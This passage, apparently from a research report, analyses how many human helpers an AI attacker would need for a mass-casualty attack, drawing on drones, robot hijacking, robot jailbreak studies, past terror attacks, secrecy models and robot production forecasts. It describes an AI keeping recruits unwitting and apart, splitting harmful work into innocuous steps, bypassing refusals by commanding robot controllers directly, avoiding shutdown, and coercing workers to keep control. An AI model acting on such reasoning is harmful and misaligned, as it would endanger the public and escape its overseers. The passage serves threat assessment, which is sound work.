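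Even large numbers of drones may kill fewer people than one would expect. One night in September 2025, Russia launched about 810 drones and decoys and 13 missiles at Ukraine, and first reports put the death toll at about four. UN monitors counted 577 civilians killed by short-range drones in Ukraine in all of 2025. These figures leave out soldiers, the main targets of short-range drones, and come from a country with air defences, warning sirens and shelters. An unprotected crowd would be in much more danger. Alt and colleagues list terrorist use of civilian drones among the large-scale risks of intelligent machines.

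### Driverless cars

By February 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. It told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants supply information that the software cannot determine with confidence, such as whether a lane is closed, but they do not normally steer the cars.

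Waymo's cars still sometimes depend on that small staff. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but many first sent the staff a request for confirmation. The requests piled up, and cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

The cars also need human hands for simple tasks. If a passenger leaves a door open, the car cannot drive off. In early 2026 Waymo was testing a scheme in Atlanta in which the food delivery company DoorDash offered nearby couriers a few dollars to close the door. When the two companies tested deliveries in Phoenix, a shop worker had to put the order in the car and the customer had to come out and collect it.

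An AI agent with an account could order a Waymo ride, but that would give it no control over how the car drives. Waymo's software is designed to avoid hitting people, so an attacker who wanted to use the car as a weapon would have to change or replace that software. In Nice in 2016, a man killed 86 people by driving a lorry through a crowd. That is probably close to the most people one vehicle could kill, and it is far below 1,000.

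### Taking over other people's machines

An AI attacker doesn't need to own a robot if it can take control of one. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on an MIT website, predicts that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot or internet-connected device much as they already use digital tools. The owner might give an agent access, or the agent might hack in.

Commercial robots have often had poor security. In September 2025 two researchers disclosed a flaw in several of the Chinese company Unitree's walking robots, including humanoids. Someone within radio range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. In February 2026 a man trying to steer his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller found that he could also reach about 7,000 others in 24 countries. He had used an AI coding assistant to work out how the machine communicated with DJI's servers. DJI said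 it had fixed the problem.

The damage from such a break-in depends on what the machine can do. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can spy on a family but can hardly injure them. Cars are more dangerous. In 2015 two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a motorway with its driver's consent, and the manufacturer then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Nobody has publicly documented a hacker taking over a fleet of robots or cars and using it to kill people.

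A fleet is a tempting target because one company sends instructions and updates to all of it. Anyone who took over that company's systems might not have to break into each machine separately. They would still have to defeat any onboard safeguards and write software that caused harm, which takes different skills from breaking in. In the San Francisco power cut, one weakness affected many cars at once, although that was an accident and the cars stopped instead of doing something dangerous. Fleets are also becoming more varied. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes different kinds of robots communicating and sharing work, so whoever controlled such a system could assign each job to the machine best suited to it.

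Alt and colleagues point out that a permanent connection to a fleet of robots creates security risks, but that cutting it could mean having to send people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut the robots down.

An attacker might also ask the language model that controls a robot to do something harmful. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports on a study with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham that tested such requests in everyday situations, such as helping in a kitchen or looking after an older person. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly accepted an instruction to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on these aids compared having them taken away to having a leg broken. Several models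 rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office staff with a kitchen knife.

The study measured what the models approved, not whether a robot could carry it out, and a robot that struggles with a plate might also struggle with a knife. The researchers posted the first version in June 2024, so the models they tested are also several generations old. Newer ones seem much harder to misuse. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts to make robots do dangerous things. Google's previous robot-planning model resisted 82%.

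Google designed this test and scored its own model. The 99.5% score is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each of 200 attempts had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. Refusals also protect people only if the attacker's commands have to go through the model that refuses. An AI attacker that has broken into a robot can send commands straight to the controller that moves the robot's joints, which has no information about what the movements are for. Even a careful model might have no reason to refuse if the attacker split the work into harmless steps, as Krook's imagined bank robber does with people.

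### Which stages of an attack could a robot take over today?

Robots are most useful to an attacker for moving things. Drones and driverless cars can already travel long distances with little or no human control if someone has loaded them and the route is suitable. Drones can also carry out the release or trigger stage, as they do in war, and a robot arm could press a button or turn a handle in a place it had been trained for.

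Robots can make or assemble things only within narrow limits. A robot can repeat a job at a prepared workbench, but people have to set up the bench, supply the materials and deal with most faults. Today's robots fail too often at unusual or delicate jobs to complete a long series of steps reliably. The average success rate in XDOF's test was 41.2%. If a robot had that chance of success at each step and only one try per step, it would complete five steps in a row about 1% of the time.

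Robots add little to an agent's ability to obtain materials, because it can order them online. Robots can carry goods around a warehouse built for them, but nothing in these tests suggests that one could fetch what it needed from an unfamiliar place. They are also poor at sustaining an attack, because they run out of power, break and need repairs that other robots mostly can't do. Greengard describes Japanese care homes where staff had to look after the robots as well as the patients, and usually stopped using the robots within days.

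Robots cannot yet replace all the people an AI attacker needs, but they can change which people it needs. A driverless car doesn't need a driver but still depends on depot staff, who would have no reason to suspect anything. Attack drones need fewer pilots than before, but somebody still has to arm them, and that person would be much harder to deceive.

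## How many hands would a mass-casualty attack need?

Robots cannot yet do all the physical work of an attack, so it matters whether sceptics are right that killing many people takes many helpers, some of whom would refuse or go to the police. Past attacks give some support to both parts of this claim, but less than one might expect.

### Participants and deaths in past attacks

One man killed all 150 people on board Germanwings flight 9525, including himself, in March 2015 (Flight Safety Foundation, *Intentional Acts*). The co-pilot waited until he was alone in the cockpit, locked the door and deliberately flew the aircraft into the Alps, according to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone*, a summary of the official French investigation.

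On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, counted more than 2,600 deaths at the World Trade Center, 125 at the Pentagon and 256 on the four planes, including the hijackers.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more people but killed far fewer. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. The cult spent millions of dollars on weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 injured thousands and killed 12 people according to Olson (1999), or 13 according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. About a dozen insiders carried out the cult's crimes. Ordinary members worked in its weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for.

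The table adds three other cases. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated the number of participants in Rwanda, and the number for 7 October 2023 comes from the Israeli army.

| Attack | People who carried it out | Deaths, not counting attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Germanwings 9525, 2015 | 1 | 149 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | About a dozen insiders | 12 or 13 |
| Mumbai, 2008 | 10 | 166 |
| 11 September 2001 | 19 | Nearly 3,000 |
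| Hamas-led attack on Israel, 2023 | More than 5,000 | About 1,200 |
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | 175,000 to 210,000 | At least 500,000 |

Deaths do not rise in proportion to the number of attackers. The Germanwings co-pilot and the 11 September hijackers killed about 150 people per attacker, while the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide killed around three each. These famous cases show what is possible, but most attacks kill few people or nobody.

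Much of the difference comes from what the attackers used. The hijackers carried small knives, box cutters and sprays, but they took over airliners that other people had built and fuelled, and two of the planes hit towers where up to 50,000 people worked. In Rwanda many of the killers used machetes and clubs, so each killing took someone's physical effort. An attack of that kind needs many willing people, and the sceptics' argument applies well to it.

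A single attacker also needs the right skills and access. The co-pilot could kill 149 others because he had a pilot's licence, an airline job and a seat in the cockpit. An AI that persuaded a random stranger to help would gain none of these.

Counting only the people at the scene also leaves out those who prepared or directed the attack. Handlers in Pakistan directed the Mumbai gunmen by phone, and other people had trained and armed them. By 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission, al-Qaeda had experienced leaders, a system for vetting and training recruits, communications, intelligence gathering, and ways to move people and money. An AI attacker could probably do the communications and research by itself, and perhaps manage the money. It would struggle to replace the training camps or the refuge the Taliban gave al-Qaeda in Afghanistan.

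Statistics on terrorist groups also suggest that larger groups don't necessarily carry out deadlier attacks. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) analysed attacks around the world from 1968 to 2008. Among 80 groups with at least two deadly attacks, larger ones attacked more often. But after controlling for the number and pace of attacks, the researchers found no significant relationship between a group's size and the death toll of its worst attack. They compare a growing group to a factory that adds production lines, because new cells carry out more attacks in parallel without making each one deadlier.

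This does not show that one person can do as much damage as twenty, because the study measured the size of whole organisations, not of the teams behind particular attacks. A large group may send a single bomber. The size estimates were also rough, and attacks that kill 1,000 people are too rare to learn much about them from the data.

Clauset and Gleditsch argue that labour limits how often a group can attack, because people have to conceive, plan and execute each attack, and they say this work cannot be automated. An AI attacker could take over the conceiving and planning. If Clauset and Gleditsch are right about labour, the more immediate effect might be more attacks by small groups rather than deadlier ones.

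### Twenty tasks and sixty recruits

As with a single errand, spare recruits make a plan more reliable but less secret. A simple model shows how these effects compete over many tasks. Suppose that a plan has *k* tasks, that the attacker gives each task to *m* recruits, and that each recruit does it properly with probability *r*. Each recruit also has a probability *t* of alerting someone. If all of these events are independent, the chance that every task gets done and nobody raises an alert is

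*S* = [1 − (1 − *r*)*ᵐ*]*ᵏ* × (1 − *t*)*ᵏᵐ*.

The table uses invented figures of 20 tasks, a 90% chance that a recruit succeeds and a 2% chance that a recruit alerts someone.

| Recruits per task | Total recruits | Every task done | No alert | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12% | 67% | 8% |
| 2 | 40 | 82% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 60 | 98% | 30% | 29% |
| 4 | 80 | Almost 100% | 20% | 20% |

With one recruit per task, the plan usually fails because somebody makes a mistake. Using three per task almost removes that problem and raises overall success from about 8% to 29%, even though the chance of an alert more than doubles. Success is highest with two per task, because beyond that the extra risk of an alert outweighs the extra reliability. Every helper adds danger for the attacker, as the sceptics argue, but a plan involving dozens of people can still have a substantial chance of success.

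The number of tasks matters even more. With five tasks instead of 20 and two recruits for each, the chance of success would be 78%. Better planning could therefore partly replace recruits by reducing the number of tasks.

Several of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, and some overstate the attacker's chances. A success rate of 90% is very high for strangers hired online. If recruits succeeded only half the time, the attacker's best option would be to hire 100 people, which would give only a 7% chance of success. The model also assumes that mistakes are independent, but extra recruits don't help if the plan rests on a false belief. Aum kept attempting biological attacks for years, apparently without making anyone ill, and more members would probably not have helped.

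Other assumptions make the attacker's position look worse than it is. The model assumes the attacker hires all the spare recruits at the start. If it instead replaced recruits only after they failed, up to twice for each task, it would need about 22 recruits on average and would have a 63% chance of success. But it would need time and a reliable way to check each recruit's work.

In the model, every alert also ends the plan, which is far from true in reality. In August 2001 a flight school student, Zacarias Moussaoui, aroused suspicion by asking for fast-track training on large jets. Officials arrested him for breaking immigration rules, but nobody connected him to the wider warnings of an attack. The 9/11 Commission also found that several would-be participants had dropped out and that others could not get into the United States, yet the attack went ahead. If only one alert in ten led the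 authorities to stop the plan, an attacker with 60 recruits would succeed 87% of the time. Nobody knows the true proportion, and arrest figures for Russia's online recruits are too patchy to provide an estimate.

### Helpers who do not know, and helpers who all suspect

People who don't know what they are part of have little reason to alert anyone. Suppose 18 of the 20 tasks look ordinary, and each recruit doing one has only a 0.1% chance of raising an alert. The other two tasks are plainly sinister, and each recruit doing one has a 10% chance. With three recruits per task, the chance of overall success is 49%, compared with 29% when every recruit has a 2% chance of raising an alert. Nearly all the remaining risk of an alert comes from the six people who can see what they are doing. The number of knowing helpers is therefore a better guide to an attacker's chances than the total number of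 helpers.

Recruits are also unlikely to become suspicious independently of one another. If they receive similar messages from the same client, they may all believe the cover story or all doubt it. Suppose the story is good enough in nine plans out of ten that nobody raises an alert, while in the tenth each recruit has a 20% chance of raising one. The average chance per recruit is still 2%, but the chance that none of 60 recruits raises an alert increases from about 30% to about 90%, because the alerts are concentrated in the few badly disguised plans.

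It can also work against the attacker. Recruits who know each other can compare what they were asked to do and recognise a plan that none of them could have seen alone. News of one arrest might also alert people who had thought their errand was harmless. An attacker could make this less likely by keeping its recruits apart.

### How quickly do secrets leak?

The best-known attempt to calculate how long a group can keep a secret comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. In the model, each of *N* conspirators has a probability *p* of exposing the secret in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance of exposure within *y* years is then

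*L* = 1 − *e*^(−*y*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]).

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals. Edward Snowden revealed an American internet surveillance programme after about six years. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, about 25 years after an effective cure became available. Frederic Whitehurst exposed bad forensic science at the FBI about six years after managers learned of it. The surveillance case gave the lowest estimate of *p*, about four in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave the highest, about 60 times that.

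At the lowest rate, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of being exposed within four years. To keep the risk of exposure below 5% for ten years, a conspiracy could have at most about 1,250 members. People often cite such results as proof that big secrets come out.

But the same formula implies that small plots hardly ever leak. If twenty people tried to keep a secret for a year, the chance of exposure would be about 1 in 12,000 at Grimes's lowest rate and 1 in 200 at the highest. For a plot lasting a year, the 2% chance per recruit in the model above is about 80 times Grimes's highest figure. Taken at face value, Grimes's work undermines the idea that a few dozen helpers would give an attack away.

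The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, who wrote the most detailed critique of Grimes's model, points out that Grimes used only conspiracies that became public, because nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. This makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Grimes also counted whole institutions, including all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency. If only 300 of them had known about the programme, the estimated leak rate per person would be 100 times higher. Grimes chose large numbers deliberately, to avoid understating how well conspirators keep secrets, but they make the model a poor guide to small plots.

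*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) also cites an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the three whistleblowers worked at the institutions and discovered what others were doing, so they were not conspirators themselves. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their results in medical journals. Dentith adds that some people in a conspiracy may not realise they are in one, and the same may be true of people who help with an attack.

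The mathematics has problems too. In Grimes's curves, the chance that a conspiracy has already been exposed falls when conspirators die or leave. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this is impossible. Grimes accepted the point, and the journal's editor said the results for groups of constant size still stood. Another reader objected that three cases with such different leak rates could not support a general estimate.

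Even for groups of constant size, the formula limits expected leaks to at most one per year, so a conspiracy of everyone on Earth would still need three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused the lowest leak rate but calculated by the week. A conspiracy of about 890,000 drug company employees would then reach 95% in 45 weeks, compared with about three years under the yearly calculation. For a group of 20, the time unit makes almost no difference.

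Two further objections to the argument from leaks apply especially to attacks. Hagen notes that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, and an attacker usually needs it only until the attack happens. Ross argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that most versions of the argument cannot rule out new conspiracies, and that none can rule out a small one that never needs to add members. Plots to attack people are often new and small.

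Still, these scandals involved employees who had lawful jobs and a lot to lose by speaking out. A stranger asked by an AI to help with a murder has much less reason to stay quiet, so the leak rate could be far higher than any of Grimes's estimates. But people sometimes keep quiet about mass murder. Timothy McVeigh told an army friend, Michael Fortier, that he planned to bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City. Fortier declined to take part but did not warn anyone, and the bomb killed 168 people in April 1995. The Germanwings co-pilot told no one of a plan, as far as investigators know. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had recommended that he get psychiatric hospital treatment, but neither his employer nor the aviation authorities heard about it.

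Larger plots can also survive a leak, because a warning protects people only if someone understands it and acts on it before the attack. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year in advance and judged it too ambitious for Hamas to carry out. Japanese police were preparing to raid Aum when its leader found out and ordered the subway attack, probably to prevent the raid. The police searched the cult's buildings two days after the attack.

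### Harm that spreads by itself

With an infectious disease, the number of deaths depends far less on how many people help the attacker, because each person who catches it can pass it on without knowing. The attacker does not have to recruit or pay these carriers, and they cannot reveal the plan because they don't know about it.

Suppose that an outbreak begins with *a* infections and that each infected person infects *R* others on average. After *n* rounds of spread, the total number of infections is

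*a* × (1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *Rⁿ*).

If *R* is 2, meaning each infected person infects two others on average, ten initial infections become 20,470 after ten rounds. Twice as many helpers might cause 20 initial infections, which would become 40,940, but the original ten would reach 40,950 after one more round. Doubling the number of helpers therefore gives the outbreak a head start of only about one round. If *R* is 0.5, each initial infection leads to about two in total, however long the outbreak lasts, so the harm stays proportional to the number of initial infections.

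The toll of a natural outbreak depends heavily on the disease and the response. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed 774 before health workers stopped it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. COVID-19 was much harder to contain, partly because people could spread it before they felt ill. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Both diseases spread this widely without any organisation to carry them.

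Self-spreading harm reduces the need for people at the release and sustain stages of an attack, but not necessarily at the earlier ones. Someone or something still has to obtain or make the agent, and Aum's failures suggest that money and committed members are not enough to do so. In *H* = min(*K*, *M*, *E*), the number of deaths that effectors allow, *E*, could be huge even with one helper, so knowledge (*K*) and materials (*M*) would set the limit. Security at laboratories and checks on their remote customers could then protect people better than relying on one of many accomplices to reveal the plot.

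## How soon could machines take the place of people?

An attack that needs many hands must use people until there are enough capable robots to replace them, and so far there are very few. Omdia estimates that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025 (reported by TechNode), while IDC (2026) counts more than 18,000. Shipments then jumped. Estimates for the first half of 2026 are about 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global (reported by TechRepublic, 2026), more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research (2026), and nearly 25,000 from IDC (reported by Koetsier, 2026).

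The firms' counts differ even for single manufacturers. AgiBot, the Chinese company that shipped the most robots, shipped 8,400 by one count and 9,700 by another. But all three firms found that shipments had nearly quadrupled within a year or grown faster.

IDC's counts are the highest, at about 43,000 robots in eighteen months, or one humanoid for every 86,000 of the world's roughly 3.7 billion workers. Most of these robots don't do ordinary work. By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, research and data collection (recording examples to train other robots). Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Smart Analytics Global instead reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. Part of the difference may come from how uses are labelled, since a robot rented out to dance at events could count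 as either entertainment or commercial use.

An AI attacker might not need a humanoid robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each kind factories made in 2025 and how quickly output was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
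| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The most common machines are the least able to replace people in manual work. Drones can carry things and strike targets, but they can't assemble anything, and most robotic arms are fixed to a factory floor. Machines that can do varied manual work in places built for people are still scarce, and shipments of humanoid robots are a rough guide to how long they will remain so.

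### Forecasts that keep rising

Forecasters have mostly underestimated this market. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) also predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030. Shipments passed 10,000 in 2025, and if the current forecasts of 50,000 to 60,000 for 2026 are right, they will pass Omdia's 2030 figure four years early. The bank Morgan Stanley began 2026 by forecasting 14,000 shipments in China that year, then doubled this to 28,000 and raised it to 50,000 in June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Berg Insight forecast 16,000 shipments worldwide for all of 2026, according to I-Connect007, which is fewer than any of the three counts for the first six months.

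Longer-term forecasts have changed even more. Goldman Sachs (2024) quadrupled its estimate of humanoid robot shipments in 2035 to 1.4 million. The bank has since raised it to 6.5 million, according to 龙 in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用* ("Goldman Sachs raises its humanoid robot forecast fourfold"). Yole Group and Interact Analysis (2026) are more cautious, and Interact Analysis does not expect rapid commercial growth until 2032. The table gives yearly shipments and the growth each forecast implies.

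| Forecaster | 2030 | 2035 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 500,000 | No figure | 70% from 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs | 890,000 | 6.5 million | 86% from 2026, then 49% |
| Yole Group | 136,000 | 2.1 million | 76% from 2025, then 73% |
| Interact Analysis | No figure | Just over 700,000 | 34% from 2026, if 50,000 ship that year |

These organisations' published forecasts have so far been too low more often than too high, although all of them have something to sell and so might exaggerate. Goldman's 2024 report warns investors that the bank may have a conflict of interest, and research firms earn money from reports on markets that excite their customers. The early growth may not last, which is a better reason for caution. Denain and Rivière point out that it started from a tiny base, and that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the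 robots can't yet do much useful work.

Even rapid growth would leave robots rare for years. If shipments grew from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, as Smart Analytics Global expects, manufacturers would ship about 1.1 million robots over the five years. Even if none broke, there would be one for every 3,300 workers. The firm doesn't expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years.

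### If robots suddenly became useful

These forecasts could all be far too low if robots learned to do most manual jobs, because almost every employer would then want them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 112 people together gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*).

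Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly factories could increase production of humanoid robots if robots became far more capable at the end of 2027 and money no longer limited production. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible and think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck.

The first delay is building a factory, which takes at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West. The second is getting parts, especially precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and even if robot makers bought the entire current supply of the scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers can expand production, since the gears are much easier to make than computer chips.

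People would still do much of this work. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. But if output started at 10 million and doubled every year, the total number of humanoids made would pass a billion in the seventh year.

Lee, the sceptical journalist, expects a slower process. In the debate with Cotra, he predicts 10 to 20 years between the first robot with all the necessary human abilities and a world with 100 million to a billion affordable ones. He had visited Starship, whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements, and thought the robots would soon be everywhere. They needed no major breakthrough, but six years later they were still not everywhere, although the company had grown a lot.

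### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière leave out the possibility that could speed things up most, which is that robots help to build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, set out how this could happen in three stages:

1. AI systems take over the planning in factories, mines and building sites, and tell human workers what to do. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
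2. Robots replace the workers. Automated factories make robots, machine tools and more factories, and the whole stock doubles about once a year using today's physical technology.
3. Microscopic machines build things with atomic precision and copy themselves in days or weeks.

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes the same stages and discusses whether doubling times could fall to a week.

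Small differences in the doubling time have enormous effects. If there are *N*₀ robots at the start and their number doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years there are

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

In ten years, a million robots would become a billion if their number doubled every year, 32 million if it doubled every two years, and fewer than six million if it doubled every four years.

Binder makes the most detailed case for a doubling time of about a year, using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. In today's economy, building more factories is of limited use without more workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Binder imagines an economy in which robots and computer chips do all the work, so it can manufacture its own workforce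 and put all its output into expanding. Physical output then doubles about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, because they are a small part of total output.

The calculation gives little indication of when this could begin. Binder assumes AI that can do any intellectual job as well as a person and at a competitive cost, and accepts that current systems are not close to this. Binder argues that such an AI could also operate machinery, because people have done skilled physical work by remote control since the 1940s, when they began handling radioactive material through mechanical arms. This is good evidence that a machine with clumsy hands can do difficult work, but weaker evidence about cost, since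 people mostly used such equipment in places too dangerous to enter.

Growth would also be slower in the first few years than the doubling time suggests, because the economy would start with few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, faster than Denain and Rivière think likely without help from robots.

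Lee's main objection concerns repairs. A human body can work for decades, while a robot may have to go back to the factory when one motor in its elbow wears out. Suppose that each robot helps to build *b* new ones a year and lasts *L* years on average. The number of robots then grows at a yearly rate of

*g* = *b* − 1/*L*.

When *b* is 1, robots multiply quickly if they last ten years but only replace themselves if they last one. If they lasted a week, each would have to build successors at a rate of more than 52 a year to keep their numbers steady. The American tables include the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, but most equipment in 2017 was mature machinery, and new kinds of robots may wear out much faster.

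Another objection is that some jobs will be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Lee thinks this work is harder to staff because it is spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of a job, that person has to be in Chile. Moving people is slow but possible, so the problem Lee describes seems more likely to delay this growth than to prevent it.

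Even large increases in the cost of mining raw materials would not slow growth much, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out, and Binder estimates that if people chose to stop burning fossil fuels, the economy would double in about two years instead of one.

Some readers of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that its estimates were too cautious. One criticised it for treating the speed at which living things reproduce as a limit, since evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design. Another thought that the best workers are so much better than average that AI-directed labour could achieve far more than Davidson and Hadshar assume. Living things show that very fast copying is physically possible, but nobody knows how to build a microscopic machine that copies itself and also makes useful goods, so the third stage remains much more speculative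 than the second.

### The work that keeps AI running

A large attack would require far fewer robots than AI systems would need to survive without people. Under Cotra's strict test, AI systems are self-sufficient only if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

The power supply would probably fail first. People bring fuel to power stations, repair the grid and maintain the buildings that house the computers. Data centres have backup generators, but their fuel usually lasts only a day or so unless someone delivers more. Chips last for years, but replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Some workers mine very pure quartz, others turn it into silicon wafers, and specialised factories etch circuits onto the wafers with machines that few companies can build. Lee adds more ordinary jobs, such as climbing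 telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them.

Much of the knowledge needed to run the world's chip factories is not written down. Lee thinks that if all their employees vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could need decades to get the factories running again. Lee's reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, because demand for AI chips is growing faster than the factories can expand. Cotra adds that a very capable AI could also learn as people do, by reading the manuals, doing the job badly and improving through trial and error.

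Cotra guesses that AI systems now depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but nobody has counted them. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain, work out how many people could disappear without affecting the AI, and track how that number changes.

Cotra and Lee disagree much more about dates. In January 2026 Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They differ partly because Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware, while Lee worries about hands, batteries and repairs. General-purpose models got better at controlling robots in the autumn of 2026, which supports Cotra's view of the software but doesn't show how long a robot's joints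 will last.

Lee also named evidence that would change his mind, including a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones. The jump in shipments in 2026 is some evidence of this kind, but it would be stronger if more of the buyers were replacing workers with them.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra divides automation into three levels:

- Adequacy: machines can just about keep an industry going without people, however badly.
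- Parity: removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: the industry would do better without any people.

Even farming has not reached adequacy by this standard, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people to operate them. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within about two years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data, so automating power stations, mines and chip factories would mainly require building and installing enough machines. But the forecasts of robot production suggest that this could take a long time.

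### Why an AI might keep people alive and working

The need for human upkeep does not restrain an AI set on destruction. It does restrain an AI that wants to last, but such an AI could misjudge how much it still needs people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the few remaining workers are.

The AI might also need much less than Cotra's definition requires. Unlimited growth takes mines and chip factories, but a few copies that only had to run for several years might manage with stored spare parts, solar panels and some robots capable of basic repairs. This would be precarious, but an AI might accept it if its developers would otherwise switch it off.

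An AI that carried out a smaller attack and left the power grid intact would be at greater risk from the authorities' response than from a lack of maintenance, because they might find and shut down the computers it ran on. This risk applies to any AI with the goal of continuing to run, even if it can maintain its own hardware.

Keeping people at work would often serve such an AI better than killing them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for important physical jobs. They could get that labour through wages, deception or force. In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that AIs might even get people, some of them unknowingly, to build robots with hidden back doors. Those robots would help end the AIs' dependence on human workers.

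The danger grows well before machines replace every essential worker, because a smaller workforce would be easier to control. If AI systems need tens of millions of people in many countries, some of those people can strike, flee or sabotage the equipment. Cotra argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

### Which dependence weakens first?

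Finding human helpers will probably get easier long before AI attackers can do without them. RentAHuman alone has about 18 profiles for every humanoid robot in IDC's counts, though many of those profiles may be inactive. An AI agent with an account and some money can hire people there without waiting for robot factories, gears or batteries. Lee expects AI to be able to direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do all their jobs at a reasonable cost.

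AI could also reduce the skill that helpers need. If an AI could guide a stranger through work that now takes an expert, it would have many more people to choose from, and fewer of them would recognise danger. It is uncertain how far this can go, because some skills take months of practice that spoken instructions can't replace. Still, guiding people this way requires better AI and a cheap camera, which will probably come sooner than millions of reliable robots.

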